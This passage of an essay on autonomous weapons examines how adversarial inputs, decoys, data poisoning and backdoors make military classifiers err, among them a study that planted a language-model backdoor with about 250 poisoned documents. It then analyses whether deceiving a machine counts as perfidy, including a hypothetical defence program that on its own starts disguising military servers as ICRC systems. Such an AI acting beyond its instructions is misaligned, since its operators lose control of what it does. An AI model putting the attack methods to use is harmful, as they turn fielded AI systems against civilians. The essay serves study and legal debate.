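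Suppose the two policies continue for ten years, with one campaign a year. The aircrews will wrongly kill about 100 people on average. The drones have a one in ten chance of destroying a village each year, but if engineers permanently remove the flaw after the first disaster, it can happen only once. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, so the drones' expected toll is 65 deaths. After 30 years, the averages would be 300 for the aircrews and 96 for the drones.

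This is a strong reason to prefer errors with a common cause, and it doesn't rely on any special theory about how to value deaths. But it does depend on the corrections working. If only half of them work, the drones' expected toll over ten years rises to about 80. If none do, it is 100, the same as the aircrews'. An army can also correct human errors by changing its training, its rules or the lists it gives its crews.

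Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, object that machine learning proceeds by trial and error, so its improvements will often be "paid for in lost lives". The objection is strongest when a force uses a war to find flaws it could have found on a test range. It is weaker when the force tested the weapon thoroughly, because armies also learn from soldiers' fatal mistakes. Correcting a weapon's errors benefits future civilians, but it doesn't compensate the people those errors have already harmed.

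### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz object mainly to "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising become the dominant logic of killing, rather than to how often a weapon errs. They trace it through colonial wars, Nazi policy, the American pursuit of high body counts in Vietnam and the American drone programme, but explicitly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

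Renic and Schwarz argue that such systems degrade both the people they target and the people who run them. A targeted person is treated as an instance of a category, with no chance to show that the category is wrong. Using work by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, they describe how those who run the system lose their moral restraint as they defer to its apparent authority, focus on their own routine task and stop seeing the targets as human.

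Renic and Schwarz locate the affront to human dignity in the process of targeting, so most of this objection would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone. If the process wrongs people, it also wrongs the enemy soldier whom the drone identifies correctly. Their argument therefore can't show that a machine's mistakes are worse than a soldier's.

Some of the history Renic and Schwarz recount concerns error. In Vietnam, American troops treated people in conical hats or loose "black pajamas" as potential enemies, and this crude category led to many wrongful deaths. But soldiers applied it, so the case counts against rigid categories whether people or machines use them. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge that people often err, citing Larry Lewis's finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

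Renic and Schwarz's most important challenge to the comparison of the ten villages is that it assumes both policies would cause the same expected number of deaths. A system that makes killing easier may lead a force to attack more often. They quote Barack Obama's remark that the machinery of the drone programme "started becoming too easy". They don't prove that autonomous weapons will have this effect, and the rise in strikes after Project Maven reached Somalia had several possible causes. But if a new weapon halved the share of attacks that are wrongful and the force attacked three times as often, it would carry out 50 percent more wrongful attacks than before.

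## How an enemy makes a classifier err

In the comparison between aircrews and drones, a chance event such as the first snow triggered a shared flaw. An enemy who discovers a trigger can produce it on purpose. An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal designed to make a classifier err, and armies in Ukraine are already trying crude versions on each other's drones. An enemy may also be able to tamper with a classifier before it goes into a weapon.

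### Why tiny changes add up

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, θ, to reduce its loss *J*(θ, *x*, *y*), which measures how wrong its answer is for an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The enemy leaves θ alone and changes the image to increase the loss. If η is the list of changes to the image's pixels, the enemy looks for:

the η that maximises *J*(θ, *x* + η, *y*), where no pixel changes by more than ε

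The limit ε is small enough that a person still sees the same picture.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show how such small changes can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The enemy brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Every change raises the score, and the total increase is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the weapon attacks when the score is above 0, an object that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5 and is attacked. If each of *n* inputs changes by ε and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score shifts by ε*mn*, so the shift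 can grow with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because most of the changes would cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the enemy achieves. A classifier can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still be easy to fool on purpose. Training on noisy images doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues' network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial images, and training it with random noise left the error rate between 86 and 90 percent.

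Real image classifiers aren't linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same explanation to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that adversarial changes take. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that researchers have not agreed on the cause. The linear example shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

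### Objects and patterns in front of the camera

An enemy usually can't edit the images inside a drone, but can change what its camera sees. Early adversarial images often stopped working when the angle or lighting changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) overcame this by searching for a surface pattern that fooled a classifier on average across many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it from 100 different positions. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. It had recognised an ordinary printed turtle every time. The researchers had picked the label "rifle" at random, which suggests that many other labels could have worked too.

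Anyone looking at the object would see a turtle, perhaps with odd markings. Projected light can be harder to notice than markings. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers projected barely visible light onto a stop sign, and an AI system read the sign as a 30-mph speed limit. The researchers needed only a cheap projector, a camera and a computer.

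Other patterns hide people. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed square about 40 centimetres wide that lowers a detector's score for the presence of any object. When they added it digitally to photographs of pedestrians, the detector found only 26 percent of the people it had found before. With a square of random noise instead, it found 87 percent, so the pattern did more than cover part of the body. A printed version also seemed to work on video, but it had to be held in the right place, and the researchers gave no success rate. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a pattern that can make a detector miss everything in an image, wherever it is placed in that image, without having to cover the person.

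These experiments used detectors that are now many years old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current weapons. They also produced two kinds of error. A pattern that hides a fighter causes a false negative, so the deployer misses a target. The turtle is a false positive, which can kill a civilian. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, imagines an enemy who makes a weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. There is no publicly known case of this in war.

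### Somersaults, zebra stripes and dummies

The reported military cases are much cruder than the turtle. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a squad of Marines walk around in front of a robot for six days to train it to detect approaching people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

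The Marines didn't need access to the software. They guessed that it had learned what walking people look like, and deliberately created a distribution shift. The story comes from a DARPA official whom Paul Scharre interviewed for a book, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial didn't reflect what AI could do even in 2023. The trial is still a good example of how quickly people can find a gap in training data when they have a reason to look.

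In mid-2026, Russian trucks in Ukraine began to appear with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over dark green paint. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares them to the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's course. The patterns are probably meant to keep a classifier's score for "truck" below the threshold for an attack. They also make the truck more conspicuous to a human observer, so they are useful only where no Ukrainian operator is likely to be watching.

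Nobody has published figures on whether the stripes save trucks. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, says this depends partly on the drones' sensors and algorithms, and on how they combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Paint may do little to hide a hot engine from a thermal camera. In Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says the stripes make the trucks unlike the classifier's training images, but any one design will have a "brief shelf life". Ukrainian engineers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

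Newdick suggests that engineers could teach drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. That would work only while nothing else had similar stripes. If a classifier learned that stripes mean "enemy truck", a civilian lorry with striped advertising could become a target, and the enemy could exploit the rule by painting stripes on other things.

Russia has also covered parked bombers with old tyres since about August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. That supports the idea that tyres can hinder recognition, but it doesn't show how many bombers they saved.

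Decoys instead give the weapon something that looks like a target. In November 2026, *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported that Russian forces were putting mannequins in trenches, where an AI system could mistake them for soldiers. A drone that attacks a mannequin wastes its warhead but harms nobody, unless people are nearby.

False signals can deceive weapons that don't use cameras. Russia launches foam and wooden decoy drones, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, alongside its armed ones. Each decoy carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make the decoy resemble an armed drone. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up about half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender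 who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends more than 50 times what the attacker did.

Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, has a commercial interest in the subject but is careful about the evidence. He proposes the effect on automated classifiers but did not observe it. A decoy might fool a classifier at first, then fail once engineers add confirmed examples to the training data.

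### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model malfunctions. Kwik traces the risk to the shortcuts developers take when they lack data. They may download public datasets without checking where the images came from, pay outsiders to label them, or adapt a model someone else has trained. Each shortcut gives strangers a chance to influence the classifier. Armed forces also face this risk, since the Pentagon has used gig workers to label images for its drone programmes.

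Crude poisoning can make a classifier worse at everything, which ordinary tests may reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because it takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoored classifier for American street signs that worked normally, except that it classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor could also survive retraining for another task, so a developer who adapts someone else's model may inherit its backdoor.

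A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance in one scene in a million, a test on 3,000 vehicles has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. The drone could make no mistakes in that test and still attack whatever carries the trigger.

A large training set may not protect a model from a few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a weapon's image classifier may behave differently. No army has publicly reported finding a backdoor in a weapon's classifier, but armies would have good reason to keep such a discovery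 secret.

The table compares what each method requires and what a bystander would see.

| Method | What the enemy needs | Would a person at the scene notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned object, such as the turtle | The classifier or a similar one | They would see the object, but not what the pattern does |
| Printed square that hides a person | The detector or a similar one | Yes, the square is plainly visible |
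| Stripes, boxes, somersaults | A good guess about the training data | Yes, at once |
| Dummies and false radar signals | Knowledge of what the weapon looks for | Usually for a dummy seen up close; not for a radar signal |
| Poisoning | Influence over data, labels or a reused model | No, the tampering happened long before |
| Backdoor | The same influence, plus a way to show the trigger | They might see the trigger, but it could look harmless |

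### Transfer and captured drones

An enemy who lacks the weapon's classifier can sometimes use another one to develop an attack. An input that fools one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is possible because models that learn similar tasks tend to have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how attackers can train a substitute to imitate a model they can't inspect, then design their input against the substitute.

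A change designed to fool one network is far from certain to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit reader misread 89.4 percent of images altered to fool it, and 40.9 percent of images altered to fool another version of the network. Thys and colleagues found that their printed square transferred poorly to detectors with a completely different design. An army that adapts a public model for its drones makes transfer easier, because the enemy can download the same model and design its attack against that.

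Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, notes that the recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia drone was still readable. An army that captured such a drone could test in a workshop which paint designs lower the software's scores, instead of counting how many trucks survive on the road.

An enemy is likely to get a copy of a cheap drone's classifier sooner or later, because many of these drones crash or fail to explode. Suppose only one drone in 100 leaves a readable computer behind. After 300 launches, the chance that the enemy has recovered at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the whole fleet runs the same classifier, one recovered computer gives the enemy a copy of the classifier used by every drone.

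Encrypting the software or erasing it on impact would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for outside investigators to learn why a drone killed civilians. An army could reduce this second problem by keeping a copy of every version it deploys and a record of which drones used it, though the families of the dead would then depend on the army to release that information.

### How well defences work

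The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers create adversarial images during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. In 2014 it cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit reader on adversarial images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, though they used a quick and fairly simple attack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model trained to resist one kind of attack may fail against others, and that this training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks.

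Current defended models still make many mistakes under such attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard for a person to see.

| Model | Right on ordinary images | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended reference | 93.6% | not given |
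| Range of the defended models | 50–84% | 26–64% |
| One of the stronger defended models | 78.8% | 62.1% |

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives similar figures for another set of defended models, which correctly classified roughly 70 to 79 percent of ordinary images and 39 to 54 percent of attacked ones. The defence may not account for all the accuracy lost on ordinary images in *VanillaBench*, because almost all the defended models learned without extra training data and the reference model may have had more.

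Whether the defence reduces the total number of mistakes depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose the undefended model misclassifies every attacked image. It misclassifies only 6.4 percent of ordinary ones, while the stronger defended model misclassifies 21.2 percent of ordinary images and 37.9 percent of attacked ones. If fewer than about 19 percent of the images are adversarial, the defended model makes more mistakes overall. A drone that passes thousands of ordinary cars for each disguised truck could therefore endanger more civilians with the defence than without it. These figures are for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and won't carry over to a weapon that only separates trucks from cars, but its makers would have to do the same calculation and count false positives separately.

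These tests also cover only small digital changes. A printed square or a coat of zebra paint changes some pixels completely, so a defence against changes of up to 4 steps gives no protection against it. Engineers can train on examples of known patterns, compare the camera with a thermal sensor, or check where every training image came from, but none of these makes a classifier immune. Amoroso and colleagues argued in 2022 that no software patch could remove the danger of adversarial inputs and poisoning, because both exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. The results for 2026 show that defences can considerably reduce the danger of adversarial inputs but are still far from removing it.

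### What is new about deceiving a machine

Soldiers have always deceived one another. In 1944, an American unit of about 1,100 men, including artists and set designers, impersonated much larger forces with inflatable tanks, recorded sounds and false radio traffic. Before the Normandy landings, Allied deceptions strengthened the Germans' belief that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. People still fall for such tricks. In January 2025, Maurin pretended over the radio to be in a trench near Pokrovsk and called for help, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker there to check. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher placed in plain view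 near well-hidden real equipment to mislead human drone operators.

Soldiers were already deceiving machines during the Vietnam War. Communist troops hung bags of urine next to American sensors that detected people by smell, and played recordings of trucks beside hidden microphones. American bombers then attacked empty jungle.

However, a trick is easier to repeat against a classifier than against a person. Maurin's unit fooled the Russians several times by pretending to hold positions it was leaving, but each attempt gave them another chance to become suspicious. A classifier that doesn't learn in the field will keep giving the same answer to the same image until someone updates it. An enemy that captures a copy can also test tricks on it before using them, which the Allies couldn't do with a German general.

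Some tricks also give bystanders no warning. Kwik gives the example of a model that copes with a heavy snowstorm but fails because of a bumper sticker. A driver with such a sticker would have no idea of the danger, whereas villagers who walk up to an inflatable tank can see what it is and may realise that it will attract bombs. So far, tricks that bystanders wouldn't recognise have been shown only in the laboratory. The zebra stripes, tyres and mannequins in Ukraine are obvious to anyone who gets a good look at them.

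The third difference is that a trick that works on one drone may work on every copy. Deceiving one commander could already send thousands of soldiers to the wrong beach. But to make a hundred gun crews mistake the same bus for a tank, an enemy would have had to fool each crew, and any of them might have noticed something wrong and warned the rest. A pattern on the bus might be enough to fool a hundred identical drones.

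An enemy can raise the expected number of errors from a shared flaw. In the earlier example, a trigger with a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing would make all 1,000 drones err, so the expected number of errors was one. If an enemy learns of the trigger and produces it one time in ten, the expected number rises to 100, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Error rates from peacetime tests therefore can't show that drones and soldiers are equally dangerous to civilians unless the testers also let a capable opponent try to fool both.

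## Feigning protected status to a machine

A soldier who fools a drone into holding fire has usually broken no law. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses, which are deceptions that break no rule of IHL, and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The zebra stripes and mannequins in Ukraine clearly count as ruses. But the same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy, which means leading the opponent to trust that someone has legal protection, with intent to betray that trust. Examples include faking surrender, wounds or civilian status. The drafters were thinking of human opponents, and lawyers disagree about how the article applies when the deception fools only a classifier.

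In the first of three hypothetical cases, military trucks broadcast the radio identification code of a medical convoy, the deployer's drones let them pass, and the trucks then launch munitions that kill soldiers. In the second, fighters sew a patch onto their jackets that looks like random blotches but makes the drones' classifier label them "civilian". They walk up to a command post and shoot the guards. In the third, the fighters do the same with a patch that stops the detection program from drawing a box around them.

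### Confidence in what?

The "adversary" in Article 37 is the side being deceived, here the deployer. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) divides the definition of perfidy into three parts. There must be an identifiable act, the act must invite the opponent to believe that the law protects someone, and it must let the deceiver intentionally betray that belief.

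Broadcasting a medical code clearly invites the belief that the sender is protected, because the code is a public signal with a known meaning. The protocol's 1977 technical annex, in the text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), provides for a radar code reserved for medical aircraft. The "civilian" patch is harder to classify, since it conveys nothing to a person. The hiding patch invites no belief about protection, because the software does not detect the wearer. It resembles camouflage, which a soldier may use to blend into a background but not to pose as a civilian in a crowd.

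In *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, Akkuş (2025) rightly argues that a fake video of a unit surrendering could be perfidious if the unit then attacks. Akkuş says the same of a fake video in which a commander orders troops into a trap. But a false order, even if deadly, makes no claim to legal protection, so it looks more like misinformation, which is a permitted ruse.

The legality of making a truck look like a tractor is disputed even when the disguise is meant to deceive people. Henderson and colleagues mention the bomb that killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008, reportedly hidden in an apparently civilian vehicle. Rogier Bartels argued that killing with military equipment disguised as a civilian object is perfidy, and Kevin Jon Heller argued that it isn't. A patch that makes a machine label a truck as a "tractor" would raise the same dispute.

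Whether a pattern hides its wearer or disguises the wearer as a civilian can also depend on how the deployer built its classifier. If the only categories for people are "soldier" and "civilian", any pattern that lowers the score for "soldier" raises the score for "civilian". The same jacket might cause one drone to classify its wearer as a civilian and another to miss the wearer entirely. It would be odd if the wearer's guilt depended on a list of categories the wearer had never seen, so it has to depend on what the wearer's side knew and intended.

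### The strict reading

On the strict reading, perfidy must deceive a person. Price (2020) defends this reading in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, using the example of an enemy who kills officials by sending their pacemakers malware disguised as the manufacturer's update. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations, thought this would be perfidy. Price agrees with the minority, who held that only a human being can have confidence.

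Price's argument starts from the wording of Article 37, which refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and a computer has no beliefs. An adversary is also someone who can be killed or injured, and a machine can't be. The American military commission rules and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

Price also compares deceiving a computer with using the other side's passwords. The law permits using an enemy's passwords because armies are expected to guard them, but it protects flags and emblems because these can't work if armies hide them or keep changing them. The comparison suits the "civilian" patch fairly well, since the patch exploits a weakness that the deployer could look for and try to fix. It suits the medical code badly, because medics have to use a code that everyone knows, so the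 deployer can't keep it secret.

Under the strict reading, whether the enemy has deceived a person depends on who cancels the attack. It has if a drone reports "medical convoy" and an operator calls off the strike, but not if the drone calls off the strike by itself. Price acknowledges a similar oddity with pacemakers, where the malware is perfidious only if the owner has to approve the update. He replies that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that the rule exists to keep communication between people trustworthy. But an army that loses soldiers to a fake medical convoy will trust the next convoy less, whether a person or a machine accepted the false signal.

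In 2024, Kwik also preferred the view that a machine cannot be fooled, because it only executes its programming. He offered this as a preliminary thought and accepted that one could instead treat the weapon as an extension of the deployer's will. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, likewise concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense was "highly limited, if not impossible". One of her examples was a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag.

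### The functional reading

Both later changed position. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) argue that Article 37 already covers some deceptions of machines. They cite Kwik's earlier paper on the gap that the strict reading leaves, but don't discuss his change of position.

White and colleagues ask whether the deception made the other side behave as the law requires towards someone with protection. If a drone would otherwise have attacked lawfully, but holds fire because its classifier returned "medical", it has relied on the signal in the sense that matters. Their definition has four conditions:

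- The deceiver simulates a sign of protected status.
- The deceiver designs the simulation to exploit the other side's AI system.
- The system responds with lawful restraint, such as holding fire.
- The deceiver exploits that restraint to harm people.

The definition covers the medical code. White and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to the "civilian" patch, even though it isn't a recognised sign, if the enemy designed it to produce that label and then exploited the result. Their example is a signal that sounds like random noise to people but a classifier identifies as a medical convoy. The hiding patch still falls outside the definition because it doesn't simulate protected status.

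The functional reading better serves the purpose of the rule, but the strict reading is closer to its wording. The wording matters most in a criminal trial, because the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A state could therefore breach Article 37 on the functional reading, even though the International Criminal Court might have to acquit the officer who designed the patch.

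### Proving an intent to betray

On either reading, the deceiver must intend to betray the trust. A commander who fits trucks with a false medical code and loads them with munitions leaves little doubt about that intent. Fighters with the "civilian" patch may say they only wanted to stop the drone from labeling them soldiers. Kwik points out that this is often true, because an enemy without access to the software can't see which label it returned. He thinks intent is easier to establish if the enemy aimed for a protected label.

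The enemy designers' goal for the patch could show whether they knew it would make a drone classify soldiers as civilians. They knew if they wanted to raise the score for "civilian", but may not have known if they wanted to lower the score for "soldier", unless they had tested the patch on a captured drone and seen the result. Investigators would need the enemy's files to find out which goal it was, and few armies would hand these over.

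A machine may also learn the trick by itself. White and colleagues limit their definition to deliberate deception by the people who design or operate the system. They expect states to claim that a deception was an unforeseen result of a system's learning, and say that checking this claim would require access to the system and its design history. By contrast, evidence that a person feigned protected status can be as simple as a photograph of a soldier in a UN uniform. The Case Matrix Network lists evidence of such feigning among the proofs of treacherous killing.

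### Deceptions that kill nobody

Article 37 forbids perfidy only when it leads to death, injury or capture. Henderson and colleagues note that destroying a building or a car by perfidy does not violate the article. If the false medical convoy destroys only uncrewed drones and an empty depot, it has not violated this rule. The article doesn't mention failed attempts. The ICRC's commentary includes them in the prohibition, but the *Tallinn Manual* experts were divided on whether they count.

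An attack can be perfidious even if the people killed were not the ones deceived. As Price recounts, the *Tallinn Manual* treats an ambush that follows a fake offer of surrender as perfidy even if the victims never heard of the offer. But the deception must be the proximate cause of the deaths. Fighters who use the "civilian" patch to reach a command post and shoot the guards would meet this condition. If they used it only to get home, and fought in ordinary uniform a week later, they probably wouldn't.

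Some writers call a betrayal without casualties "simple perfidy". Kwik considers it undesirable because it still undermines the protections of IHL. Henderson and colleagues mention the rescue of hostages held by the Colombian rebel group FARC, in which government forces used a white helicopter and pretended to belong to a humanitarian organisation. Such a trick can save lives but also make armed groups suspicious of aid workers who later arrive by helicopter.

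The table applies the elements to the three cases, assuming that no person sees the classifier's output.

| | False medical code | Patch read as "civilian" | Patch that hides its wearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites confidence? | Yes, through a public signal | Only if a classifier's label counts | No |
| Belief in legal protection? | Strict: no. Functional: yes | Strict: no. Functional: yes | No |
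| Intent to betray? | Usually easy to infer | Depends on whether the enemy sought or knew the label | No |
| Death, injury or capture? | If the munitions hit people | If the fighters shoot or capture someone | Possible, but not enough by itself |
| Strict reading | Not perfidy, but probably misuse of a protective signal | Ruse | Ruse |
| Functional reading | Perfidy | Perfidy | Ruse |

### Misuse of emblems

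The medical code depends less on this debate because a separate rule, Article 38 of the protocol, prohibits improper use of the red cross and of other protective signs and signals that the treaties recognise. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, 2025) describes this prohibition as absolute, applying whether or not the user intends a betrayal, anyone gets hurt, or the sign deceives a person or a machine.

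Kwik and Wiese apply the rule to software that defends military networks and learns by trial and error. Such a program might find that attackers leave ICRC systems alone, and start disguising a military server as one of them without being instructed to. On their reading, this would still violate Article 38. They think disguising the server as an ordinary civilian one, purely for defence, would probably be allowed, like camouflage.

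The rule has gaps when applied to weapons. Falsely sending the radar code for medical aircraft misuses a signal listed in the protocol's annex, but sending a code that only one army's software treats as medical may not count as misuse. A blotchy patch that a classifier mistakes for a red cross doesn't look like one to a person. Price would close that gap by extending the emblem rule to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. This would be a sensible reform, but it wouldn't cover the "civilian" patch, because civilians have no emblem. The choice between the strict and functional readings therefore matters most for that patch.

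### Imaginary civilians

An enemy could also protect a target by making a drone detect people who aren't there. Suppose the drone cancels an attack if it counts more than ten civilians nearby, and a pattern on the roof of an arms depot makes it count forty. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, the illegal use of civilians to deter an attack, because the trick puts no real civilians in danger. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live beside the depot, though he accepts that one can argue either way.

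If the enemy only wants to save the depot, the imaginary civilians look like misinformation and are probably a lawful ruse. The case for calling this perfidy is stronger if soldiers on the roof use the pause to shoot at the deployer's troops. The drone has then held fire because of a legal duty towards civilians, and the enemy has exploited that restraint to kill. But White and colleagues' definition refers to simulating protected status, and it isn't clear whether inventing other people with that status is enough.

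### States outside the protocol

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I. For them, the main treaty rule is Article 23 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which forbids killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously". The article doesn't mention capture, and the United States doesn't accept that perfidious capture is illegal. Many lawyers think the ban on perfidy also binds every state as customary law, but that doesn't settle its exact limits.

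The older wording fits the functional reading better because it doesn't mention anyone's beliefs. Price concedes that "treacherously" is broad enough to include deceiving a computer, but objects that the word is too vague to settle the question and that there is too little state practice in this area to clarify it. Treaty rules are more limited in civil wars. Henderson and colleagues consider the law on those wars not entirely settled, although the Rome Statute makes treacherous killing or wounding a crime in both international and civil wars.

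### The incentive to ignore protective signs

White and colleagues' main practical argument is what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably a weapon spares anything that looks medical, the more an enemy gains by looking medical. If the law allowed this deception, armies would have a reason to make their weapons less responsive to protective signs. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy (2023)* describes the same logic for people, in which punishing feigned protected status gives fighters a reason to distinguish themselves from civilians.

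Suppose 20 real medical vehicles a week use the code on a certain road. By the formula for setting a threshold, a commander who thinks hitting one of them is nine times as bad as sparing a disguised truck should hold fire until more than 90 percent of the vehicles using the code are fakes. That would take more than 180 fakes a week. If the fakes begin killing soldiers and the commander comes to see the two errors as equally bad, more than 20 would be enough. IHL wouldn't excuse attacking ambulances at those odds, but the commander would be under growing pressure to do so. Fakes are also easy to add. White and colleagues note that software can copy a successful deception across a whole fleet, while human perfidy is limited by the number of people willing to take part.

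Price also recognises that armies might avoid weapons that are good at sparing civilians, or loosen the weapons' settings, if enemies could exploit them freely. He would address this with the emblem rule, whereas White and colleagues would use the rule on perfidy. Neither rule can guarantee that an army under attack will keep respecting the signs, since a ban deters only enemies who expect someone to enforce it.

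A false medical convoy most endangers the people who later travel in real medical vehicles. After an attack by such a convoy, engineers may delete the instruction to spare vehicles with the medical identification code. They may also retrain the classifier on images of the disguised trucks, which could make it more likely to label real ambulances as military.

The "civilian" patch could make an army demand more certainty before sparing someone. Suppose a drone spares people whose "civilian" score is above 0.8, and that 950 of 1,000 real civilians score that high. If the army raises the requirement to 0.99 and only 700 reach it, the drone will no longer spare 250 civilians who had nothing to do with the deception. A lawful hiding patch could have a similar effect if an army that keeps missing fighters lowers its threshold for attack. But posing as a civilian does more specific damage, because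 it makes looking harmless a reason for suspicion.

### Authenticated digital emblems

A sign that is hard to forge would remove part of the incentive to feign protected status. Since 2020, the ICRC has worked with research institutions on a digital emblem to mark hospital computers, aid organisations' servers and similar systems as protected. The ICRC chose a design called ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that the ICRC presented a prototype, developed with the university ETH Zurich, on July 9, 2026.

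The emblem is a cryptographic signature. In a typical scheme, a trusted authority holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement such as "this server belongs to a hospital". Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid one requires the secret key. Kwik and Wiese therefore think defence software would be extremely unlikely to imitate the emblem.

The digital emblem project is still years from routine use. National Red Cross societies have tested the prototype, but Swissinfo expects further testing to take several years. Two standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the International Telecommunication Union, are also involved. *Digital Emblems* by Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), a July 2026 draft from an IETF working group, so far lists only use cases and requirements. In November 2026, the ICRC introduced the project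 at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, which had selected it as an outstanding case, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

States would also have to write the emblem into law. They could amend the protocol's technical annex, which already defines the flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that either route would bring the emblem under the existing rules, including states' duty to suppress abuse. He also responded to the worry that marking hospitals makes them easier to attack, saying that some may have feared the same for military ambulances when states adopted the red cross in 1864, but "the opposite proved true".

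The ICRC designed the emblem for computers and networks, so using it to identify an ambulance to a drone would extend its intended use. A drone without a radio link could still carry a receiver and check signatures against stored keys. But an enemy could steal an ambulance's transmitter. It could also record the signal and replay it from a truck, unless each signed message included the time and place. A dishonest government could sign certificates for its own military trucks, but the signature would show which authority had vouched for them, which would make intent easier to prove than with a blotchy patch.

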